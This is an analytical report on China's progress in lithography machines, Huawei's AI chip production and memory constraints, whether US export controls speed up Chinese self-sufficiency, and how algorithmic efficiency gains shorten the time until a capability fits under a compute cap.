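China knows that EUV works and roughly how. ASML tried liquid xenon in its light source before it settled on tin, and a newcomer can skip that step. China has also hacked ASML and hired some of its former employees. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, seven industry experts rated skilled people as China's scarcest input for making chip equipment, about as important as money, blueprints and machines to inspect combined. People with the right know-how can save years, and ASML has little power over them once they are in China.

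Money is less of a problem for China than it was for ASML. China's main chip investment fund aims to invest $48 billion in its current phase, with lithography as an explicit target. Demand could also be higher and more certain. ASML's suppliers were unsure EUV would ever be profitable, and its early customers wanted tens of machines a year, mostly to make phone chips. Chinese chipmakers could want more than 100 a year for AI.

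Most reasons to expect a slower pace concern the last stretch, turning a machine that works into one a factory can rely on. Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML machines whenever they could get them, so domestic machines have had little of the daily use that exposes faults. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its factory. That is changing, partly because of export controls and partly because Chinese factories have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers since the end of 2025.

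A lack of good suppliers is harder to fix by decree. ASML could buy optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, which were already the best in the world. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese companies hold under 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion DUV machines use. A Chinese machine that needs Japanese photoresist is still vulnerable to export controls. One missing input can delay the whole effort, so even great progress on light sources might not make leading-edge chips possible any sooner.

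A newcomer could also try an approach that doesn't copy ASML's. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator, which would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around. An American company, xLight, is working on a different kind of accelerator source. The AI Futures Project is very sceptical of these approaches but does not rule them out, which seems fair given that no commercial machine uses them.

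**AI's effect is the hardest to estimate**, and none of the sums in the table include it. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help write. Better simulations could replace some experiments, automated laboratories could run the rest faster, and AI systems doing the research could learn more from each one. But someone would still have to polish the mirrors and run the machine for thousands of hours to see what breaks.

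A calculation with invented proportions illustrates how much this could matter. If half of ASML's 12 years went on design, programming and analysis, and AI made that half five times faster, the total would fall to 7.2 years (6 + 1.2) and the forecast would move from 2037 to 2032. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the six years of physical work, which would put the date at 2031. If AI could speed up only a quarter of the work, the date would be 2034 or 2035. Automated laboratories might shorten the physical part too. ASML's history doesn't help in choosing among these numbers, because it included no comparable speed-up from AI. AI is therefore the best reason to think the forecast is too late. A government planning how long its controls will last should allow for EUV in the early 2030s, even if it considers the late 2030s more likely.

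### What China's machines could do in 2026

China's first home-made immersion DUV machines became public knowledge in July 2026. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified their maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The company planned about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five and factories were starting to test them.

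ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to Sterling in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. Aishengna plans to make about 15% as many in 2027, and it has published no figures for speed or overlay. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware blames supplier delays for the small number built in 2026. Aishengna's machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre-class chips with single exposures and could print 7-nanometre-class chips with multipatterning. JP Morgan's analysts pointed out that a handful of machines is little evidence of yield and reliability over thousands of wafers.

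UBS, a bank, is more optimistic about Chinese DUV than the AI Futures Project. It expects high-volume production in two to five years, or 2028 to 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Much of the disagreement arises because UBS is forecasting production of immersion DUV machines in general, while the AI Futures Project is forecasting large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips on them. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, but did not ship the one that the AI Futures Project counts as capable of 7 nanometres until 2015. Aishengna could be building dozens of machines a year by 2029 without any being used for large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips.

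China's most advanced known EUV machine is a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to Reuters, former ASML engineers built it by reverse engineering and finished it in early 2025. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble old lithography components. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. It produces EUV light but had made no working chips by December 2025. Its main weakness is its optics, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's.

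The Chinese government wants working chips from this prototype by 2028, and people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Either date is consistent with a forecast of commercial production in 2037 or later. ASML took ten years to get from its full prototype of 2010 to commercial production. If a machine that makes working chips corresponds to that prototype, the same delay would put commercial production for the Chinese project between 2038 and 2040.

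UBS also looked at EUV, comparing Chinese patents on light sources and lasers with ASML's record. It found China about where ASML stood in 2004, 15 years before mass production, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Adding 15 years to 2026 gives 2041, though UBS says only that a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade. Patents are useful because they're a different kind of evidence from the age of the machines. But they are a poor guide to a secret project, and UBS's comparison leaves out the mirrors, where China seems to be furthest behind.

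In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source in Shanghai. It has an output of over 15 watts and 90% domestic components, and the company hopes to commercialise it in three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts. If speed were proportional to power, a machine with Langdao's source would process about six wafers an hour, against ASML's 230. Another Chinese source, built to a different design by a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology, has reached around 100 watts. Langdao's high share of domestic parts is more interesting than its power, since the Shenzhen prototype depends on foreign parts. Langdao also lists over 100 hours of continuous running, but EconoTimes could not verify that the model on display was the one with those specifications (*Langdao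 Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, 2026).

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that South Korean experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University, thinks China's announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects need to show results. Both explanations are plausible and are good reasons to discount public exhibitions, but they apply less well to the Shenzhen prototype, which China was trying to hide.

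### A newcomer that can buy the machines

Japan's Rapidus gives some idea of how much of the delay comes from the machines. Toyota, Sony and other large Japanese companies set it up in 2022, with heavy government support, to make 2-nanometre chips in a country that had fallen several generations behind. It gets its process technology from IBM and can buy EUV machines from ASML, the first of which arrived at its Hokkaido factory in December 2024. In July 2025 Rapidus announced that it had made working 2-nanometre transistors, and it aims to start volume production in 2027.

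If the schedule holds, Rapidus will have taken five years from founding to volume production. It has made working transistors but has yet to prove that it can make complete chips with good yields at a price that wins customers from TSMC. Still, a newcomer allowed to buy the equipment could take several years, while one that has to invent it would need a decade or more. Rapidus does not threaten the controls, since Japan is an American ally and restricts chip equipment itself, but its success would add one more advanced chipmaker whose government has to agree to them.

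### From machines to AI chips

China can make AI chips without waiting for any of these machines, because SMIC already has machines from ASML. It is currently short of memory. Epoch AI modelled the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and estimates that it will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, compared with an estimated 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power. At the extremes of the model's uncertainty, Huawei reaches 6%.

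Most of Huawei's chips in 2026 get by without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China:

| Huawei chip | Memory | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

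The last column is calculated from Epoch AI's figures, which rate each Ascend 950 at about half an H100 and attribute the rest of the total to the 910C. The HBM stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese companies bought some 13 million stacks before American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on HBM from Chinese memory makers and smugglers.

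If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Chinese memory makers will have expanded, and Nvidia will have only 11 times as much HBM. But Nvidia's chips will have improved faster than Huawei's and will get about 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which leaves a gap of about 100 times. From then on, Huawei's older manufacturing process will account for more of the gap, and extra memory will help it less.

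Smuggling could raise Huawei's output without closing the gap with Nvidia. In a deliberately extreme Epoch AI scenario for 2028, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it can get at home. That would cost over $40 billion and raise its output from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI describes the estimate of current smuggling, which is based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, as highly speculative.

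The 1% figure probably understates what Huawei could do if it had to, because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which supply over 40% of the computing power in the 2026 estimate. Those chips are good at the first stage of answering a query, when a model reads the input, and worse at generating the answer. Huawei has no more of them in its plans through 2029, but it could change those plans if memory is short. Huawei's software is a reason to expect less, because it is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site.

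Huawei also plans to make better chips without EUV by stacking one layer of circuitry on another. It hopes that by 2031 two layers of 5-nanometre-class circuitry will have as many transistors per square millimetre as a single 1.4-nanometre layer. Most of the tools for bonding the layers fall outside export controls, and China is strong in packaging. Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first and plans to use it for AI chips in 2030. Yield is again the difficulty: if 12% of large chips work, only about 1% of randomly matched pairs will. Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) calls it unclear whether this unusual method can produce leading-edge chips. Nvidia expects to stack denser circuitry two years sooner than Huawei.

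These comparisons with Nvidia are about keeping up with the frontier, but reaching a fixed capability doesn't require that. On paper, the chips Huawei makes in 2026, running together at a fifth of their rated speed, could perform in about a month as many operations as it took to train Grok 4. In practice, nobody could gather them all for one job, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that the software might not support such a training run. But in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, though it would be more than half of the world's total AI computing power in May 2026.

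## Do export controls shorten their own window?

Many of Huawei's customers would have bought from Nvidia if American rules had allowed it. Critics say those rules are turning Huawei and China's toolmakers into serious suppliers sooner than would otherwise have happened. If that is right, the controls weaken the chokepoint they depend on. There is fairly good evidence that the controls have sped up Chinese toolmaking, but the evidence is much weaker for lithography, which matters most. There is little sign that the controls have left China with more computing power than it could have bought on an open market.

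### From one cancelled licence to a defence bill

For decades the United States let China buy chipmaking machines that were some years behind the best. The present controls began in 2018, when the United States cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American chips. In July 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, cancelled ASML's licence to sell an EUV machine to SMIC. In December 2020 the United States barred SMIC from buying American equipment needed only for chips of 10 nanometres and below. In October 2022 it applied some machine controls to the whole of China and restricted Americans from helping its advanced factories. Japan and the Netherlands then tightened their own rules, though not quite as much. This chronology comes from *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

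The 2022 rules also banned the sale of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China. The Trump administration stopped sales of one of these, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That December, the administration announced it would allow the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. A January 2026 rule let officials consider H200 licences case by case instead of presuming refusal. By 11 May they had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026).

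Few of these chips reached China at first. American licences required buyers to use them inside China, while Beijing told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. In July an American official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August China was issuing import licences, but most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the start of December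 2026, Nvidia is allowed to sell approved Chinese buyers H200s but not its newer Blackwell chips, and it is shipping neither.

Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries. A rule issued in November requires overseas data centres that serve these companies to identify their end users, and adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

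Congress may go further. Lawmakers want to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). None of the three was yet law the next day, when Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described their terms:

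- The **AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The **Chip Security Act** would require exporters to track the location of advanced AI chips or monitor their inventory.
- The **MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules. The original bill banned servicing for five Chinese chipmakers, but negotiators have softened this to a licence requirement.

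### How a control could defeat itself

Suppose SMIC needs an etching machine and can choose between an American model and one from Naura, China's largest toolmaker. An unreliable machine can ruin many wafers, so SMIC buys the American one. Because Naura's machine never runs on a busy production line, nobody finds its faults, and the next model is no more attractive.

A ban on selling an American chipmaking machine to SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, helps its Chinese competitor Naura in three ways. Naura gets a guaranteed customer. SMIC's engineers tell Naura what breaks and have a strong incentive to help fix it. And officials who want to subsidise Naura can point to the ban as proof that the country needs a domestic supplier. Sales and subsidies pay for a better model, which wins more orders. After a few rounds SMIC may prefer Naura's machine even if it can buy the American one again, in which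 case lifting the ban would not restore the chokepoint.

Export controls can weaken later controls by leading China to become self-sufficient sooner. Supporters of this argument don't always mention that a ban still can't give China chips sooner than selling them would. Suppose, using invented dates, that China would become self-sufficient in 2042 if left alone, or in 2036 if controls begin in 2022, and that a dangerous AI capability appears in 2030. Controls that began in 2022 would remain effective for six years after the capability appeared, while controls first imposed in 2030 would be effective for twelve. But waiting until 2030 would have let Chinese companies buy the best chips and machines for eight years, and one of them might have developed the capability itself.

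Holding the controls in reserve also works only if China does nothing to prepare, and it probably would prepare. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began removing American equipment from its supply chain, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on it full-time. According to CSIS, no significant American control applied to YMTC at the time. The company had seen what happened to ZTE. Fear of a ban can therefore push Chinese companies to replace American equipment, as a ban would, without denying China anything.

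### What has happened to Chinese toolmakers

Chinese machines made up 35% of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from 25% in 2024 and ahead of the government's 30% target, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). Three years earlier the share was about 10%. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found a similar pattern by type of tool when it compared Chinese toolmakers' shares of the world market in 2019 and 2024.

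| Type of tool | Chinese-made share of Chinese purchases, 2025 | Chinese firms' share of world sales, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | Over 40% | Under 3% to almost 9% (with cleaning) |
| Deposition of thin films | Over 40% | 2% to 7% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% | – |
| Lithography | 18% | Almost no change |

Even the 18% for lithography overstates China's progress, since most of those machines are for packaging or for older generations of chips. In atomic layer deposition, the most advanced way of depositing films, Chinese companies had under 1% of the world market in 2024.

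Direct testimony also supports this mechanism. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes a former Naura employee who says that factories like SMIC preferred American equipment and gave Chinese firms no real chance until the restrictions of 2023, when they "had no choice". Naura is now testing etching tools on one of SMIC's 7-nanometre lines, and its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was more than four times its revenue for all of 2020. The testimony is thin evidence because it comes from one former employee with an interest in the matter, but it matches the order of events.

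The jump from about 10% to 35% still probably overstates the effect of the controls. The latest figures come from China's semiconductor industry association, which has an interest in showing that its members met the target. The starting point is also uncertain, since CSIS put the share at 9.6% in 2023 and cited another estimate of 15%. Chinese factories were also stockpiling foreign machines in those years because they expected tighter rules. Stockpiling temporarily lowers the domestic share, which then rises when the stockpiling stops, even if Chinese toolmakers sell no more than before.

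Beijing also requires chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. It never published the rule, but SiliconANGLE (2025), drawing on a Reuters investigation, reported that companies have to show compliance when they build or extend a factory. The rule leads chipmakers to choose Chinese machines even where they could legally buy foreign ones. The Decoder calls it a direct response to American restrictions. The resulting sales count as an effect of the controls only if Beijing would not have imposed the rule anyway.

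### China wanted independence before the controls

CSIS gives reasons to think that Beijing might have pursued self-sufficiency in chips even without export controls. A national plan called for it in 2006. In 2014 China set up its main chip investment fund, which invested in AMEC, a maker of etching tools, the following year. In September 2015 a government roadmap set targets for chipmaking equipment, including domestically made immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. CSIS also mentions $1.3 billion of state support for Naura in 2021, but that came after the ZTE episode and the first restrictions on SMIC, so it is weak evidence of what China would have done without them.

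These plans show that China wanted independence before the controls, but they are less useful for judging whether the controls sped up its progress. Seventeen years after the 2006 plan, Chinese factories were still buying 85–90% of their equipment abroad. That share then fell to 65% within two years. A supporter of the self-defeat argument can reasonably argue that Beijing always had the ambition and the money, and that the controls gave Chinese equipment makers the customers they had lacked.

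The best evidence that export controls do not shorten their own window comes from research spending. CSIS added up the research budgets of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found very fast growth from 2015, well before the main controls, and somewhat slower growth after 2021. It suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 alarmed China but left its toolmakers free to buy American components and hire American experts, and that the controls of 2022 and 2023 took away much of that help when Chinese investment could hardly have risen faster anyway. CSIS accepts that stockpiling could explain the slowdown equally well. Its data also leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, and any secret surge in spending would most likely be at Huawei.

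Another reply is that China has done best in industries without export controls. It dominates the production of solar cells and the machines that make them, although the United States never restricted those machines. Tesla trained local suppliers for its Shanghai factory, which gets more than 95% of its parts from within China. Those suppliers now also serve Tesla's Chinese competitors. So selling to China and working with its companies can create rivals too.

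China has made the least progress in lithography, which has the tightest controls, as defenders of the controls point out. But lithography is also the most complicated kind of chipmaking equipment, which is why governments chose to control it, so the table above doesn't prove that controls hold China back. CSIS thinks complexity predicts China's progress better than controls do, which counts against both the claim that controls always speed China up and the claim that they always slow it down.

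### Controls on chips and controls on machines

A ban on chips takes effect at once. McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. A ban would therefore delay China's access to that much computing power by two or three years, if sales would otherwise have been that large. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases suggest that sales would have been smaller.

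The ban also helps Huawei, whose revenue from AI chips was $7.5 billion in 2025 and should reach about $12 billion in 2026. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from 66% in 2024 to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, had said that the share was zero and that American policy had "largely backfired".

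Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, because SMIC's output and the supply of memory limit its production. While it sells everything it can make, export controls that remove Nvidia as a competitor mostly raise Huawei's prices, and the price of its main AI chip has reportedly risen by about 20%. Higher profits will pay for better chips later, but they add little computing power now. The more lasting effect may be on software. In April 2026 DeepSeek released a model optimised for Huawei's chips, after giving Huawei's engineers early access and Nvidia's none. Each such project makes it easier for the next customer to move away from Nvidia. Chinese companies still mostly rely on Nvidia to train the largest models, though, as *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) suggests.

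Controls on chipmaking machines work more slowly than controls on chips, since machines already in China keep running. They are also why SMIC has struggled to get past 7 nanometres, which limits every Chinese AI chip. Selling the machines would not keep China dependent as selling chips might, because a chip is obsolete within a few years, while a lithography machine makes chips for a decade or more. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers also trained staff at Chinese factories to use their equipment and sometimes did research on advanced processes for the factories.

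However, the argument that export controls defeat themselves is strongest for controls on chipmaking machines. Toolmakers need a working factory to learn from, and a ban on foreign machines gives Chinese toolmakers one. The size of this effect depends on what else the ban covers. If Chinese toolmakers can still buy foreign components and advice, they gain a protected market and can build machines to supply it. If the ban covers those too, they still gain customers but will find it harder to build good machines. SMIC makes its advanced chips on imported machines that need parts and maintenance, so the servicing rules in the MATCH Act could cut its output within months. Those rules would also give Chinese factories a strong reason to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. The factories already use third-party engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running.

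Alternating between tightening and loosening export controls is harmful, whatever their design. CSIS warns that half measures bring nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. The record on the H20 and H200 fits this warning well. Every reversal reminded Chinese buyers that Washington could cut them off, while the approved sales gave them some of the computing power that the controls were meant to deny.

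### Computing power now or independence later

McGuire argues that what matters is the computing power China loses now, and that Huawei's small output is evidence that the controls work. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* counters that the pressure will ease as Chinese supply grows. It adds that some supporters of the controls now expect a clear American advantage to take a decade, by which time very advanced AI may already exist.

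Barath Harithas makes nearly the opposite prediction in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, that the controls will hold China back more as time passes. He projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, more than half of them Nvidia chips weakened to comply with American rules. He thought that was enough for China to put 100,000 chips in one place and match the largest American training runs of the time. But by 2030, when a single frontier model may need millions of chips, he expected that China would no longer be able to collect enough from smugglers, permitted sales and domestic factories.

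Both predictions can be right, because China could fall further behind at the frontier and still make enough chips to reach a fixed capability. A government that uses controls to delay a particular dangerous capability should therefore worry more that they will defeat their own purpose than one that only wants to stay ahead.

### The satellite precedent

American export controls on satellites had a similar effect. In 1999, after a scandal over technical help that American companies had given to China's rocket programme, the United States began to regulate commercial satellites and their parts as munitions, so even sales to allies needed the same kind of licence as weapons. European manufacturers responded by designing satellites without the controlled American parts, and some of these flew on Chinese rockets. By one widely quoted estimate, the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing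 fell from 83% in 1999 to about 50% in 2008. A law signed in January 2013 allowed the rules to be relaxed, and most commercial satellites returned to ordinary export licensing in 2014, although the ban on sending them to China remained.

Satellite orders slumped after the telecoms crash, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the US export rules caused. The case still shows how quickly customers leave when someone else can already make the product. The United States was acting alone, and European companies were already good at building satellites. In chipmaking, the closest equivalents to those companies are ASML, Tokyo Electron and TSMC, and their governments take part in the controls. China therefore has to build replacements, which takes far longer than switching suppliers. This makes the satellite case a better guide to what would happen if the Dutch or Japanese government dropped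 out than to how fast China will catch up.

### Evidence that would settle it

Purchases for older factories can help show whether lost access to foreign tools is driving China's switch to domestic ones, because foreign companies can still sell China most of the tools for making older chips. If lost access is the cause, Chinese tools should gain fastest on advanced production lines, where the bans apply, but if industrial policy is the cause, they should gain just as fast on older lines. Some of the largest known gains are on older lines. Naura, for example, makes over 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. This suggests that the cause is industrial policy or fear of future bans. To tell those two apart, researchers would need purchase records from before and after 2018, broken down by type of tool and corrected for stockpiling.

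Another test is whether substitution slows when a control is relaxed, and the H200 licences nearly provided one. When Washington reopened the market, Nvidia and AMD applied to sell more than three million chips, which suggests that Chinese companies still wanted them, but Beijing held the purchases back. McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was a bargaining tactic to get better chips. If he is right, Beijing should allow large purchases once it is offered something good enough. If it keeps refusing, substitution no longer depends on American policy, and lifting the controls would not slow it, even if they caused it.

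China's 2015 targets give a rough idea of what it expected to achieve without the main controls. It missed its target for immersion DUV. SMIC was testing a Chinese-made machine by September 2025, but low-volume production began only in 2026. China also looks likely to miss its EUV target. Government targets tend to be optimistic, so this is weak evidence that the controls haven't sped up China's progress in lithography. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers from the new DUV machines with published speed and yield, deliveries close to the 20 planned for 2027, and a first wafer exposed by the EUV prototype before 2028. If all three happen on time and large-scale 7-nanometre production follows by 2030, China will have progressed years faster than ASML did. That would be the best evidence yet for critics of the controls, though AI's help with the engineering might explain some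 of the speed.

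## How fast do efficiency gains wear down a limit on compute?

A country with a fixed stock of chips could still train better models each year, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. By most estimates, the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance falls twofold to fourfold each year. If it falls threefold a year, a capability that at first takes a thousand times more compute than a limit allows will fit under the limit after about six years. If it falls tenfold a year, as is rumoured to happen at some AI companies, that will take three years.

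### What makes a fixed capability cheaper

Better hardware contributes less than better methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is growth of about 1.4-fold a year. Specialised features, such as arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, gave a further gain of up to tenfold.

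Algorithmic efficiency has improved faster than hardware. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could correctly classify 93% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set. By 2021 it cost $5, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. The number of operations required halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold fall each year. Multiplying that by the yearly hardware gain of 1.4-fold gives about 3.6, so the two trends explain nearly all of the fall in cost.

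*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, gives three estimates of yearly efficiency gains in language models. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the figure was about fourfold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

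A newer experiment gives a lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold, for a combined reduction of 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a fifty-millionth of what Grok 4 took, and the experiment leaves out private methods and everything developers do to a model after its initial training.

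Progress can also come in jumps. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small AI company Magic, describes a model that predicts unseen text about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, using roughly a fiftieth of the training compute. The run cost about $0.5 million. If the field's efficiency tripled every year, a fiftyfold gain would take three and a half years. Magic also says its recipe is 505 times as efficient as the one it used in late 2024, but much of that gain was catching up, since Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 was already 24 times as efficient as the old recipe.

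Magic's compute saving over DeepSeek varies with the subject, from about 20-fold on mathematics papers to 120-fold on computer science papers. This is partly because Magic chose its training data for coding and AI research and gave less weight to subjects like local news. Someone training a model for a single dangerous skill could make similar choices, so the compute needed for that skill may fall faster than average.

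Running a model gets cheaper too. Gundlach and colleagues' threefold figure excludes hardware, and multiplying by 1.4 to include it gives a roughly fourfold yearly fall in the cost of using an open model of fixed ability. After a year, a user could run four times as many copies for the same money, or let one copy work four times as long on a hard problem. Patel and Han write that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data as would be best for training cost alone, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to serve. A group that needs only a few copies could skip much of that extra training.

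How officials write the limit determines which of these trends matter. Better algorithms weaken a threshold counted in operations, like the European Union's 10<sup>25</sup>, but faster chips do not. Both weaken a limit on the number of chips.

### The time until a capability fits under a cap

Suppose a capability at first takes C operations to train, a cap allows K, and the need falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the need is C/g<sup>t</sup>. The capability fits under the cap once C/g<sup>t</sup> = K, or g<sup>t</sup> = C/K, and taking logarithms gives

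t = ln(C/K) / ln(g)

A capability that first appears in a model the size of Grok 4, trained with 5×10<sup>26</sup> operations, initially needs a thousand times more compute than a cap of 5×10<sup>23</sup> allows. A run at the cap would occupy about 160 H100s for three months at 40% of their rated speed. If efficiency improves threefold each year (g = 3), the capability comes within the cap after t = ln(1000)/ln(3), or about 6.3 years. If it improves tenfold each year (g = 10), t is exactly 3 years.

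| Yearly fall in need (g) | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap | Thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Patel and Han) | 3.6 years | 7.2 years | 10.8 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 4 (Amodei's guess) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 (rumoured) | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |

Making a cap ten times lower adds only 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10, whatever the size of the initial gap. Uncertainty about g matters more, since it shifts the closing date of a thousandfold gap by almost eight years.

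If the capped actor's own compute also grows, by a factor of h each year, the formula becomes t = ln(C/K) / ln(gh). At g = 3, an actor that doubles its compute every year closes a thousandfold gap in 3.9 years instead of 6.3.

These dates apply to actors that have to train a model themselves. Anyone who can download a comparable open-weight model, or train on a stronger model's answers, can reach the same capability sooner. The formula also assumes that the capped actor learns new methods as soon as anyone does and gains as much from them as a developer with far more compute.

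### How leaders stay ahead while everyone gains

Pilz and colleagues built their model to explain why capabilities spread without the largest developers losing their lead. A developer invests i dollars in compute. Hardware converts the money into a compute budget b = f<sub>h</sub>(i), and algorithms convert the budget into performance p = f<sub>a</sub>(b). Substituting one into the other gives

p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i)) = f<sub>c</sub>(i)

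where f<sub>c</sub> is what they call compute investment efficiency. Both parts improve over time, so the same investment buys better performance each year.

Efficiency gains shift the whole curve of performance against investment up and to the left. Reaching a given level of performance then requires less investment, so more actors can do it (the access effect). The same investment also yields higher performance (the performance effect), which benefits the biggest spenders too.

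An example with invented budgets shows both effects. A leading laboratory has 1,000 units of compute, a mid-sized company has 100 and a small group has one. A dangerous capability takes 3,000 units today, and the amount needed falls threefold a year. The laboratory gets the capability after one year, the company after 3.1 years and the small group after 7.3. By the time the small group gets it, the laboratory's 1,000 units can do what 3 million could do at the start. The laboratory has had years to discover what a model of that size can do, and it still has a thousand times as much compute as the small group.

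In practice, the leaders' advantage in compute has tended to grow, because they have raised spending faster than others and keep some of their best methods private. But some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader can hardly improve on them and everyone else catches up.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can address the most severe risks by overseeing the largest developers, "at least for a time", because those developers will probably reach dangerous capabilities first. Their model assumes that an AI system's capabilities depend mainly on compute. It doesn't specify how steeply capabilities rise with compute, so it doesn't show how much better a developer with a thousand times more compute will be.

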